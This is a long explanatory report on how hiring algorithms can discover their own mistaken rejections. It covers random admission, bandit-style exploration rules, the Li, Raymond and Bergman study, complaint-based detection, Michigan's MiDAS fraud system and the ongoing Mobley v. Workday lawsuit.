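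Random checks are also inefficient when mistakes are rare. Only 16 of the 442 lowest-scoring pilot candidates graduated, so a random 90 of them would have included about three future pilots. That is enough to show that the test was seldom wrong, but far too few to learn what those men had in common. Even 24 people are a small sample for retraining. If three of them shared an unusual hobby, they would count as 30 suitable people in the weighted data, and the new model might give higher scores to applicants with that hobby.

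### The price of a place

Interviews cost little but predict job performance imperfectly. The employer has to hire people to see how they perform, and when the number of jobs is fixed, each person hired takes a place from someone else.

Suppose the employer gives ten of its 100 places in each round of hiring to randomly chosen people the model rejected. It takes those places from the people with the lowest passing scores, 45% of whom would have succeeded. After nine rounds it has the same 90 results:

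| Who gets the 90 places | Expected to succeed |
|---|---|
| People with the lowest passing scores | 40.5 |
| Randomly chosen rejected applicants | 24 |

To get this evidence, the employer loses between 16 and 17 of the 540 successful hires it would otherwise have made over the nine rounds, or about 3%. If it took the places from average hires instead, 60% of whom succeed, it would lose 30.

Whether admitting low-scoring applicants is worthwhile depends on what the employer can do with the results. If a better model produced two more successful hires per round, the employer would recover the loss in about eight rounds. If the employer learned, as the Air Forces did, that its screening was already close to the best it could do, it would know that the screening worked but would never recover the loss through better hiring.

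### Overriding recruiters at random

Cowgill's field experiment, described in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, took place at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm to predict which candidates would pass its interviews. In the experiment, the algorithm overrode experienced human screeners' interview decisions at random. Some candidates whom the screeners would have rejected therefore got an interview, and the interviewers didn't know which candidates they were.

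Candidates whom only the algorithm picked had the 14% advantage in interviews mentioned earlier over those whom the screeners also picked. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer and 12% less likely to show signs of a competing offer when negotiating pay, perhaps because other employers had overlooked them too. Once hired, they were more productive by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. If productivity follows a bell curve, the average one would outperform about 58% to 66% of the comparison group.

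The screeners had been wrongly rejecting some applicants, and the company discovered this only because it had overruled the screeners. It didn't have to accept worse recruits to find out.

These mistakes had a usable pattern. The screeners gave the wrong weight to a fairly small number of facts about candidates, and a simple formula could reproduce 70% to 90% of the algorithm's benefit. Cowgill cautions that the company might not have found that formula without first building the more complicated model. The psychologists found no comparable pattern in the Air Forces' 31 surprising cases, probably because their test already used most of the information available.

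In the experiment, the algorithm chose which of the candidates rejected by the screeners would get an interview, so people rejected by both were never interviewed. The results therefore reveal mistakes by the screeners but provide little evidence about the algorithm's mistaken rejections. To find those, the company would have had to interview some people whom both had rejected.

Cowgill also presents a theoretical model of how much randomness an employer needs. The more screeners underrate a group, the fewer of its members the employer has to accept at random to correct the error, because each person accepted does much better than expected. A small random sample is therefore most useful for correcting large mistakes, which also do the most damage.

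### Random loans and random tax audits

Lenders can approve random applicants more easily than employers can hire them, because repayment is a clear outcome and a lender with enough money can make extra loans without refusing anyone else. Of the 1,967 borrowers whom Monedo approved at random, about 1,300 fell at least three months behind on their payments.

A rough calculation suggests this can still pay for itself. If each loan was for $375, none of the late borrowers repaid anything and the other loans earned no interest, Monedo would have lost about $490,000. Kozodoi and colleagues valued better testing of a scoring model at about $29 per loan, and a random sample should improve testing at least as much as the guessed outcomes in their calculation did. At that rate, a lender would recover even this exaggerated loss after about 17,000 ordinary loans, fewer than half the number in Monedo's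 data.

Tax agencies have a similar problem with selective labels, because they discover most unreported income only in the returns they audit. If the US Internal Revenue Service audited only the returns that its scoring formula rated as suspicious, it would never learn about evasion that the formula missed. So it also audits a random sample of returns through its National Research Program, and uses the results to estimate unpaid tax and update the formula.

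Random hiring gives the people it selects an opportunity, whereas random audits burden honest taxpayers. An earlier American programme examined sampled returns line by line, and the agency dropped a round planned for the mid-1990s amid budget cuts and complaints about the burden. But a tax agency can compel people to take part, and the tax owed is a fact whether or not anyone checks it. An employer can't make a rejected applicant take a job, so its sample will lack the people who have since found something better.

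### Who bears the cost

The employer ends up with some weaker recruits but gains information, while the applicants who lose their places get nothing in return. In the nine rounds of hiring described above, 90 people with passing scores would miss out, about 40 of whom would have done the job well. Only about 24 suitable people would gain a place. If the employer managed to improve its model, the applicants who benefited most would be future ones like those 24.

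The displaced applicants can reasonably complain that they scored higher than the people who replaced them and that nobody asked them to give up a job for research. But their claim to the job depends on a score that the employer has never properly tested, and applicants just above the cut-off hardly differ from those just below it, whom the employer would ordinarily reject. The complaint is stronger the higher the displaced person scored, which is a reason to displace only applicants near the cut-off. Creating extra places would be fairer still, although the employer would then pay more of the cost.

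The people admitted at random can suffer too. In the running example, 73% of them would do badly in the job. Someone who leaves a secure job for one she will probably fail at may end up much worse off than if the employer had rejected her. A borrower who can't repay is left with a debt and a damaged credit record. An extra interview risks only a few hours and some disappointment, so employers have good reason to start with interviews.

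Consent would answer part of this worry if people knew what they were agreeing to. The pilot candidates signed a form saying they wanted to enter pilot training and would skip the college course. The recruiting boards read them a statement about the advantages, including pay of $75 a month instead of $50 and an earlier chance to become an officer. According to DuBois, the men knew they were a special group, but nothing suggests they knew that the Air Forces had waived its usual test standards for them. A man with a score of 1 might have wanted to know that his chances were very poor. None of the roughly 150 men with that score went on to graduate.

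The Air Forces had a scientific reason for secrecy, since instructors who knew a man's score might have treated him differently. An employer can avoid much of this conflict by telling all applicants in advance that it fills a few places by lottery, without telling managers who got in that way. Deciding what to tell the lottery's winners is harder. They need to know that their chances of succeeding are below average before they resign from another job, but the warning might make them less confident, or it might lead some to decline, which would make the sample less representative.

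Cowgill notes that people sometimes regard deliberately randomised algorithms as taboo or unethical. Part of the objection may be that a lottery makes arbitrariness visible. A recruiter who picks different people before and after lunch also treats applicants arbitrarily, but nobody chose that policy or has to defend it. A lottery at least gives everyone in it the same chance, and the employer can learn from the results.

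That defence doesn't apply to jobs in which a bad recruit could kill someone. An employer hiring surgeons or airline pilots can't reasonably put people with very low scores to work just to see how they do. It could admit some of them to a simulator or closely supervised training, where they would do less damage, but it would learn less about how they would have done in the job.

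## Choosing applicants the model is unsure about

When an employer fills places at random, most go to people whose results it could have guessed. In the Air Forces' experiment, the results of the first hundred or so low scorers already made it fairly clear how the rest would do. An employer can learn more from each place by giving it to someone whose prospects it is unsure about.

Computer scientists call choosing applicants the model is unsure about exploration, and picking whoever looks best on current evidence exploitation. They often study the trade-off between the two as a "bandit" problem, named after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds and sees only the payouts of the machines she plays. Playing a machine that looks second best probably costs her money, but if she never tries it, she can't find out whether it is actually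 the best. In a contextual bandit problem, she also knows something about each option beforehand, as an employer does from a résumé.

### Learning only from the apples you taste

*Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) studies a version of this problem that closely resembles screening. A learner decides whether to eat or discard each of a series of apples. Eating a bad apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only if it eats it.

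Their main result converts an ordinary learning method, which needs the right answer after every decision, into one that needs answers only for accepted cases. Suppose the ordinary method would make at most M₊ mistaken acceptances and M₋ mistaken rejections before it had learned everything. Over T decisions, the converted method makes on average at most

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

mistakes. A short calculation shows where the square root comes from. Whenever the ordinary method advises rejection, the employer accepts anyway with a small probability p. On average, it makes at most 1/p mistaken rejections before it catches one and corrects the method, so M₋ corrections cost at most M₋/p mistakes. The extra acceptances cost at most pT mistakes. The total is smallest when p = √(M₋/T), which makes each cost √(T × M₋).

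Suppose M₊ is 40 and M₋ is 10. With 1,000 applicants, the employer accepts 10% of the people it would otherwise reject and makes at most 240 mistakes. With 100,000 applicants, it accepts only 1% of the people it would otherwise reject and makes at most 2,040 mistakes, or about 2% of its decisions. If it could see every outcome, it would make at most 50 mistakes however many people applied. One-sided feedback therefore allows many more mistakes, but the maximum number per applicant falls towards zero as more people apply.

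Some problems are much harder than others under one-sided feedback. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples that translate easily into hiring. In the first, the graduates of exactly one college on an unlimited list are unsuitable. An employer who accepts everyone until somebody fails makes only one mistake. In the second, the graduates of exactly one college are suitable. Rejecting everyone is nearly always right but reveals nothing, and the number of mistakes grows with the square root of the number of applicants. With full feedback, one mistake would be enough to learn either rule. Employers who reject most applicants are usually closer to the second case.

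### What the guarantee assumes

The original guarantee assumes that some available rule is always right. That can't be true in hiring, where two people with identical résumés may perform differently. Raman and colleagues dropped this assumption and compared the learner with the best available rule, which also makes mistakes. They proved that the best possible learner makes between √(LT/8) and 3√(LT log T) more mistakes than that rule, where L measures how complicated the set of available rules is.

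If L is 5 and 100,000 people apply, the upper limit is about 7,200 extra mistakes, or 7% of decisions. With 1,000 applicants, the limit is about 560, or more than half of all decisions, so the guarantee is nearly useless to a small employer. A good method might make far fewer mistakes in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

The theory also assumes that the learner can accept as many people as it likes and see each result at once. Several newer papers change other parts of the setting. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) shows that when some rule is always right, anything learnable with random decisions is also learnable without them. This could appeal to an employer that doesn't want to defend choosing applicants at random.

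In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner choose whom to examine next, with job interviews as an example. When some rule is always right, they find four possibilities for the number of mistakes: it stops growing, grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of applicants, grows roughly with the square root of that number, or grows in proportion to it. In the problem with one suitable college, mistakes still grow roughly with the square root even when the learner chooses the order, because nothing indicates where to start.

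Applicants may also alter their applications to get through, for instance by hiding keywords in white text. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) describes a method that raises the cut-off to allow for this and learns only from records that are certain to be unaltered. In their model, someone who alters her record stops as soon as she reaches the cut-off, so a record clearly above it must be genuine. The method's losses grow with the square root of the number of applicants, but also depend on a factor of roughly (1 − δ)⁻ᵈ, where δ is how far people can alter their records and d is the number of recorded features. If δ is 0.2, this factor is about 9 with ten features and 70,000 with fifty.

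Their alternative, close to what the Air Forces did, is to accept everyone for a while, when nobody has a reason to cheat, and then settle on a rule.

### Adding a bonus for uncertainty

An upper-confidence-bound rule explores without a lottery. It ranks people by how good they might plausibly be, and works in five steps:

1. **Estimate:** predict each applicant's chance of success from past results.
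2. **Uncertainty:** calculate how far off that prediction could be, given how many similar people the employer has tried.
3. **Bonus:** multiply the uncertainty by a fixed number and add it to the estimate.
4. **Selection:** choose the applicants with the highest totals.
5. **Update:** add their results to the data and recalculate everything.

Suppose an employer has interviewed 2,000 people of a well-known type and 48 of a rare type, and counts an interview as successful if it leads to a hire:

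| | Past interviews | Successes | Estimate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known type | 2,000 | 600 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Rare type | 48 | 12 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.37 |

The bonus here is 1.96 standard errors, the usual 95% margin of error. The exploration rule chooses the rare type, while an ordinary model would choose the well-known type because 0.30 is more than 0.25. The ordinary model would then get no new results for the rare type, so it could not correct a mistaken estimate.

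If the rare type's true success rate is 25%, its bonus falls below 0.07 after about 100 more interviews, and the rule goes back to selecting the well-known type. By then, the employer has lost about five successes. If the true rate is 40%, those 100 interviews typically raise the estimate to 35%, and the rule keeps selecting the rare type. The employer then gains ten successes for every 100 interviews, as long as suitable applicants keep arriving.

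Bad luck can still make the rule give the wrong result. If only 5 of the first 48 interviews had succeeded, the rare type would score about 0.19 and get no more interviews. Many versions of the rule prevent this by slowly raising the bonus of any type the employer hasn't interviewed for a long time.

Real applicants don't fall into two types, so a trained model calculates the bonus from all their recorded features. One common formula is

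bonus = α √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

where x is the applicant's record, x̄ is the average record, V summarises how much the people already tried differ from one another, and α sets how strongly the rule favours exploration. The bonus is large for someone who differs from the average in ways the employer has rarely tried.

The bonus helps correct mistakes about unfamiliar kinds of applicant, but it does little for good applicants of a familiar kind that usually does badly. Suppose an employer has interviewed thousands of people with a certain kind of résumé and 20% of them succeeded. The employer knows that rate precisely, so the bonus is tiny and the employer rejects them all. One in five of those rejections is a mistake, but more interviews wouldn't help the employer tell which ones unless it also recorded something new about each person.

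### An exploration rule for 88,666 applications

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, *Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) tested this idea on 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019 for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a large US company. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés. Interviewing the rest took a lot of employees' time, and about 90% of those interviews didn't lead to a hire.

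The researchers trained a model on the 2,617 people interviewed in 2016 and 2017 to predict whether the company would hire an applicant if it interviewed them. They let two versions of the model choose among the 39,947 later applicants. The ordinary version picked the people with the highest predictions, while the exploration version added a bonus to each prediction before choosing, with α set at 1.96. Each month, both versions picked as many people as the recruiters had, and they retrained after every 100 applications.

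| | Recruiters | Ordinary prediction | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Estimated share hired after interview | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants. The ordinary model roughly tripled the estimated hiring rate but more than halved their share of interviews. The exploration rule achieved nearly as high an estimated hiring rate and more than doubled their share, though it wasn't designed to increase diversity. Black and Hispanic applicants received only slightly larger exploration bonuses on average, partly because they were less common in the data and partly because they differed in other recorded ways. But the rule selected only about one applicant in 18, so small differences in score could greatly affect who was chosen.

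The five-point gap between the two models may be a loss caused by exploring. But Li and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between them over time, and by the end of the period the two models' estimated hiring rates were almost the same.

If the company had 100 vacancies, it would fill them after about 370 interviews at a 27% hiring rate, instead of 1,000 at 10%. The estimates therefore don't mean that it would hire three times as many people. The figure of 370 also assumes that interviewers wouldn't become choosier when they met better candidates.

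### Estimating whom the firm would have hired

Li and colleagues dealt in three ways with the missing results for people whom the models picked and the recruiters had rejected.

They first looked at applicants the company had interviewed. They trained another model to imitate the recruiters, scored these applicants with it, and compared those it ranked highest with those selected by the other two models. Among applicants selected by either the imitation model or the ordinary model but not both, the company had hired 5–8% of the imitation model's selections and 17–20% of the ordinary model's. The exploration rule's selections were also hired more often than the imitation model's. But this comparison could be unfair to the recruiters, whose main contribution might have been to screen out very weak applicants before the interview stage.

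The researchers therefore used reweighting to estimate results for everyone the models selected, which produced the hiring rates in the table. Reweighting assumes that recruiters had no important unrecorded information. This is more believable here than in most hiring, because the recruiters never met the applicants and saw applications in a standard format. They did see some details the researchers left out, such as the name of an applicant's university, where the researchers included only its rank. The data also had overlap, meaning that everyone the models selected had some estimated chance of approval by a recruiter.

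The third method used the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency approved 50% more people than one at the 25th. If recruiters were good at spotting unrecorded strengths, people approved by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews. They didn't, which supports the assumption behind reweighting.

The researchers also looked at borderline applicants, whom a lenient recruiter would interview and a strict one would reject. In this group, applicants with high exploration scores were more likely to be hired than those with low scores, and more likely to be Black or Hispanic. Applicants with high scores from the ordinary model were also more likely to be hired, but they were less likely to be Black or Hispanic.

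This is the strongest evidence that the company could have improved its decisions, because it relies on random assignment and real interview results. It supports following the exploration rule in close cases. The larger claim, that a company could use the rule for all its résumé screening and reach a 27% hiring rate, depends on reweighting.

### What the rule could learn from old records

The exploration rule didn't decide who was actually interviewed, so the researchers had no result to give it when it selected someone the company hadn't interviewed. In Li and colleagues' example, a rule selects 50 theatre graduates, but the company interviewed only five. With only five results, the rule remains too uncertain about theatre graduates and keeps selecting more of them than a live version would. If those five were unusually good in ways the data didn't record, the rule also overestimates theatre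 graduates.

In other respects, the simulation was easier than real hiring. The rule retrained roughly once a day and received any available results immediately, while a company with several rounds of interviews would wait weeks for them.

The researchers saw no sign that either model learned anything over the 16 months. The study suggests that the exploration rule picked good people whom recruiters and ordinary models tend to miss, but not that their results then made the model better at recognising others like them.

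To test learning directly, the researchers changed the data so that the success rate of Black applicants rose steadily to 100%. The exploration rule soon selected Black applicants almost exclusively. The ordinary model took much longer to do so because it had selected so few Black applicants to learn from. When the researchers instead lowered a minority group's success rate, the exploration rule selected far fewer of its members. The rule gives people from unfamiliar groups a chance, but doesn't protect their share of interviews if they do badly.

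The study also counts being hired as success, so its results reflect any mistakes or prejudices of the company's interviewers. Only 296 of nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had job performance ratings. Among the few hires with ratings, people whom the exploration rule scored highly tended to get better ratings, while those the recruiters favoured tended to do slightly worse. This is weak evidence because the group was so small and everyone in it had passed the interviews.

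### Hiding race and sex from the rule

The rule normally used race, ethnicity and gender both to predict success and to calculate the bonus. Li and colleagues ran it again without them:

| | Applicants | Exploration | Exploration without race or sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | 13% | 24% | 14% |
| Asian | 58% | 43% | 63% |
| White | 29% | 33% | 23% |

The Black and Hispanic share fell by ten points but remained above the recruiters' 9.4%. The estimated hiring rate fell slightly.

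The rise in Asian applicants has two less obvious causes. When the rule used race, being Asian counted as a very common feature and lowered an applicant's bonus. Without race, many Asian applicants looked unusual because of their education and work history, so their bonuses went up. The rule also had to give a degree from a top university the same weight for every group, which helped Asian applicants who had one. Removing race from the data therefore changes which applicants count as unusual, but it doesn't make the rule neutral between groups.

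### Slow results and few places

An employer that explores by hiring applicants instead of just interviewing them may wait a year for each result. In the example with two types, suppose it hires ten people a week and nothing reduces the rare type's bonus until the results arrive. It could hire 520 people of that type before learning anything, when about 100 would have been enough. If the true success rate is 25%, it would lose 26 good hires instead of five.

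The bonus formula given earlier avoids much of this waste because it depends only on the features of the people selected, not on how they turn out. The employer can reduce the bonus as soon as it chooses someone and update the estimate later. The employer still has to wait a year to find out whether the rare type was worth choosing.

A small employer that interviews 20 people a year would need five years to collect 100 results about a single unfamiliar type of applicant, and by then the job may have changed. It would probably do better to use a vendor's model that learns from many employers, if those employers can agree on what counts as success.

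Exploration also benefits each company less if all of them do it. Li and colleagues point out that a company that explores alone may find strong candidates whom its competitors overlook. If all of them explore, they will compete for the same people, which would presumably help the candidates.

### Applicants treated as experiments

An exploration rule picks some applicants partly for the information they provide. They might dislike being test cases, but the rule treats them better than a lottery would, because it selects people who might plausibly be good and leaves out those who are likely to fail according to plenty of evidence.

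The person who loses her place has a stronger complaint. In the example, she has a 30% chance of success but loses an interview to someone with an estimated 25% chance because the employer has already seen many people like her. She could change that only by making herself look more unusual on her application.

Some applicants who know about an uncertainty bonus might add an odd qualification to get the bonus. *MESHA* (2026) considers a hiring platform with a limited number of interviews and shows that applicants can misreport their features to manipulate some rules designed to learn as much as possible from each interview.

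*Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) describes a method that could answer part of the displaced applicant's complaint. After some random exploration, it chooses at random among options with close estimates instead of always taking the highest. In hiring, applicants with estimates of 30% and 25% might have the same chance of an interview. The gap that counts as close shrinks as results accumulate, so later decisions depend more on the estimates. This treats similar applicants more equally, but it explores less efficiently because it doesn't seek out the people the employer knows least about.

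### Legal risk when uncertainty tracks race or sex

US discrimination law covers both treating people differently because of race or sex and using a process whose results differ substantially between groups. European Union law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. An exploration rule can raise legal problems of both kinds.

If the bonus for uncertainty uses race, two applicants with otherwise identical records can get different scores because one belongs to a group the company has rarely interviewed. Race then partly determines the uncertainty, even though the employer may say it is rewarding uncertainty and not race. Leaving race out removes the most obvious objection but makes the people selected somewhat less diverse.

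The results could still be a problem, because both versions fell below the four-fifths guideline that Bommasani and colleagues used in their study of pymetrics. In the company's data, the version that used race selected Asian applicants at about 42% of the rate for Black applicants, and the version without race selected white applicants at roughly 70% of the rate for Asian applicants. The recruiters also fell below the guideline, selecting Black applicants at about half the rate for white applicants. These comparisons are rough because they pool all the company's jobs.

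Li and colleagues argue that exploration has a legal advantage over quotas because the company doesn't have to reserve interviews for particular groups. They tested an ordinary model with a quota that matched the mix of applicants, and its estimated hiring rate was only about 10%. The quota applied to every 100 applications, so the model had to select about one Black or Hispanic applicant from each batch, whether it contained several strong ones or none. A quota over a longer period might have done better, so this test doesn't show that quotas generally reduce the quality of the applicants selected.

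### Use by employers

Li and colleagues found no reports of companies using bandit methods to screen applicants, and industry sources told them that commercial products relied on ordinary prediction. There still appears to be no public example as of late 2026. Vendors disclose little about their models, so some may use exploration without reporting it.

An employer could try this rule by giving a few interviews in each round to the applicants with the highest exploration scores, leaving most of its decisions unchanged. It would need to keep these interviews separate from any random ones. The rule selects people because they are unusual and promising, so their results can't show how many of the other rejected applicants were suitable.

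Vendors may also be reluctant to use a rule that changes while people are applying. HireVue, for example, promises that everyone competing for a job is assessed by the same locked model. A rule that learns after every 100 applications could reject someone on Monday and accept a person with an identical record on Thursday.

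## Complaints, lawsuits and legal duties as sources of correction

An employer will run a lottery or an exploration rule only if it wants to find its own mistakes. Rejected applicants can also point out mistakes by appealing, complaining to a regulator or suing. Some laws require employers to keep records or publish figures whether or not anyone objects.

### How an appeal can become a label

Sometimes an appeal uncovers a factual error. For example, the software may have missed three years of an applicant's experience because she wrote the dates in an unusual format. The employer can confirm this from her résumé without hiring her. Since the same software read everyone's résumé, the employer can then search the other rejected résumés for that format and rescore the ones that use it. One complaint can lead to hundreds of corrected scores, even if the person who complained wasn't typical.

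Most appeals won't turn up anything so clear. A recruiter will reread the application and uphold or overturn the rejection. The developer could use the recruiter's verdict as a training label, but it would be another proxy outcome, with the same faults as any past hiring decision. A recruiter who can see the low score may simply agree with it.

An appeal produces data on job performance only if the employer hires the applicant and records how she does. The employer also has to keep her original score and note that she was hired on appeal. Otherwise the developer will treat her as an ordinary acceptance and won't see that the model wrongly rejected her.

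Suppose 20 of the 900 rejected applicants in the running example appeal, and the employer hires ten of them, of whom seven succeed. The employer has found seven of its 240 mistaken rejections. The 70% success rate among these hires is higher than the 27% of all rejected applicants who were suitable, because these ten had to believe in their own case and then convince a recruiter. The other 880 applicants' silence isn't evidence that the model was right to reject them. A developer who recorded every unchallenged rejection as correct would mislabel well over 200 suitable people.

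Complaints can also serve as a warning, even if they aren't used as training labels. Five complaints in a week from people with foreign degrees are too few to train a model on, but they give the employer a reason to check how the system screens such applicants.

### Why complaints are a skewed sample

People complain only if they know that software screened them, suspect that it made a mistake and have the means to object. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) notes that there have been few lawsuits over AI hiring tools, and that experts think one reason may be that applicants often don't know when employers use them.

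Derek Mobley, who is suing the software company Workday, inferred that his rejections were automated because they often came immediately or in the middle of the night, according to HR Dive. Such clues may be unreliable. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises a court filing in which Workday says the people suing it described the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is Workday's argument, not a finding by the court. If the numbers are right, an applicant who assumed that a disputed feature was in use would have been wrong at about four employers in five.

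Applicants who know about the software still can't compare themselves with the people who got through. Objecting also takes time, confidence and perhaps a lawyer. Someone who hopes to apply to the same employer again may keep quiet.

These obstacles can make the worse-treated group look better treated. Take the earlier example of two groups of 500 applicants, here called A and B. Suppose people in group B are less likely to get past each obstacle:

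| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable people rejected | 50 | 190 |
| Share who know that software screened them | 60% | 40% |
| Share of those who suspect a mistake | 50% | 25% |
| Share of those who are able to object | 40% | 20% |
| Complaints from suitable people | 6 | about 4 |

Group B has nearly four times as many mistaken rejections as group A but makes fewer complaints. Unsuitable people also complain, which can widen the gap in complaints. The model rejected 400 unsuitable people from group A and 260 from group B. If they complain half as often as the suitable people in their group, they add 24 complaints from group A and about three from group B. A regulator who counted complaints would see 30 from group A and six or seven from group B, and would investigate on behalf of group A instead of group B.

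The employer could correct for this by weighting each group's complaints if it knew how often wrongly rejected people in that group complain. In group A, 12% do (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4), so each complaint represents about eight wrongly rejected people. In group B, only 2% do, so each represents 50. But to measure those percentages, the employer would have to know who had been wrongly rejected, which is what it was trying to find out. Checking a random sample of rejected applicants avoids this problem because nobody has to complain.

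### Finding harm to a group in individual reports

Complaints may still reveal a pattern that no single complaint could show. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that reporting systems should be designed from the start to find such patterns, but that many handle each incident separately and have had little effect beyond it. The paper contrasts these with VAERS, the US database of suspected vaccine side effects, which focuses on what many reports show together.

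*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai et al., 2025) turns this into a statistical test of whether some group makes up a larger share of reports than it should. Reports arrive one at a time, and repeating an ordinary significance test after each one would give too many false alarms, so the paper uses a sequential test, which allows for constant checking.

A series of bets can serve as such a test. Suppose a group makes up 20% of applicants. A gambler who suspects that it makes up more than 20% of complaints starts with $1. Each complaint from the group multiplies her money by 1.8, and each complaint from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8. If the group's true share of complaints is 20%, the bets are fair, since 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. Her chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most one in 20, however long she plays. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence that the group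 is over-represented among complaints.

If the group actually makes 40% of complaints, she will typically reach the threshold after about 30 complaints. Checking ten groups at once calls for a higher threshold, such as $200, which takes about 52 complaints. Those are small numbers for a large employer or a vendor.

Dai and colleagues tested their method on mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects. In both cases, it identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data that researchers had originally used to find them.

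What the result means depends on who reports. If only people who have suffered the harm report it, then

share of reports / share of applicants = relative harm × relative reporting

where both terms on the right compare the group with the average. A group with 20% of applicants and 40% of complaints has a ratio of 2. If you are confident that its members are at most 1.25 times as likely as others to report a given harm, they must suffer at least 1.6 times the average harm. Dai and colleagues set out conditions on reporting behaviour under which this kind of inference is sound. In the example with groups A and B, those conditions fail badly. Group B makes up half the applicants and sends about 40% of the complaints from suitable people, so the test would see nothing wrong with its treatment.

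Complaints are also harder to interpret in hiring than in vaccine safety. A doctor can diagnose heart inflammation after a vaccination, but a rejected applicant doesn't know whether she would have done well in the job, so her complaint is only evidence that she was rejected. A group could be over-represented among the complaints simply because the model rejects more of its members, which an employer can already see in its own records. The method would be more useful for harms that applicants can recognise themselves, such as an interview tool that can't understand them or a test that doesn't work with a screen reader.

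### Michigan's false fraud accusations

Michigan's unemployment agency made large-scale corrections to an automated system after complaints and lawsuits. In October 2013 it began using software called MiDAS to look for fraud in claims for unemployment benefits. The software compared claimants' records with those of their employers. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. People who didn't answer in time could be found guilty of fraud without anyone at the agency looking at the case. They then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

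The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from about two years. It found that 85% of the 40,195 made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. The error rate was lower when staff were involved, though they may have had different kinds of cases, and they still contributed to thousands of false accusations.

Claimants and their supporters sued in federal and state courts in 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that year. In early 2017 it settled the federal case, agreeing to review past findings and keep people involved in new ones. By August it had reversed about 44,000 findings and refunded about $21 million. The state case took much longer. In 2022, nine years after the software went into use, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages for the violation of their constitutional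 rights, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

The review could succeed because staff could use wage records and the original claim to check whether someone had misreported her income in 2014. This kind of missing outcome already exists but is hidden, like an untested patient's illness. An employer that reopened 62,784 rejections would find no record of how those people had done in the job, because it never hired them.

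The people accused also had stronger reasons to challenge the decision than a rejected applicant does. They got a letter that stated the accusation and demanded money, and the law gave them a right of appeal. The agency was supposed to have evidence of fraud before it punished anyone, whereas an employer doesn't have to prove that an applicant is unsuitable.

Michigan mostly changed its procedures, mainly by putting staff back in charge of the decision, although the reviewed cases would have made an excellent training set for a better fraud detector. Courts and settlements usually work this way. They can stop a practice and compensate people without making the software more accurate.

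### Where the Workday case stands

Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's hiring software and got none of them. He sued Workday in February 2023, and others have since joined him. They say the software disadvantages Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. The case rests on disparate impact, the legal doctrine that an employment practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group, even without intent to discriminate. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

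In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join a collective age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. This is the first of two steps, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It allows discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. The court then examines much more closely whether the claims belong together.

Lin's ruling of June 22, 2026 was about which claims could go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, describe the main points:

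- California's discrimination law can apply even to applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters.
- Workday can be directly liable for what it does on employers' behalf, whether or not the employers are liable too.
- A disability claim can proceed on the theory that software picks up indirect signs of illness, such as medical leave.
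- Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants, and another that treated Workday as an employer in its own right, because the plaintiffs hadn't had permission to add them.

None of these rulings or motions decides whether Workday's software discriminates. In July, Judge Lin refused to let Workday appeal early against a ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In September, the plaintiffs asked to bring their other claims as a class action. On November 10, Workday opposed that request and asked the court to break up the age collective. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

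*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports from court filings that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications using Workday's software. Its AI features may not have scored all of them, since customers choose whether to switch those features on. The plaintiffs also say that employers received 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made 27 million offers. With one offer for every 13 applications, nearly all of the unsuccessful applications would have failed under any system.

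### What discovery and a judgment can reveal

Discovery could reveal things an applicant can't find out alone, such as which employers turned on a feature, what score it gave her and whether a recruiter opened her file. But the plaintiffs have struggled to get the data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes an order of May 29, 2026, in which Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday didn't have to produce its customers' applicant data because it had no legal right to demand that data from them. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Beeler did order Workday to produce the workforce reports it files with the government, because it uses the same tools in its own hiring.

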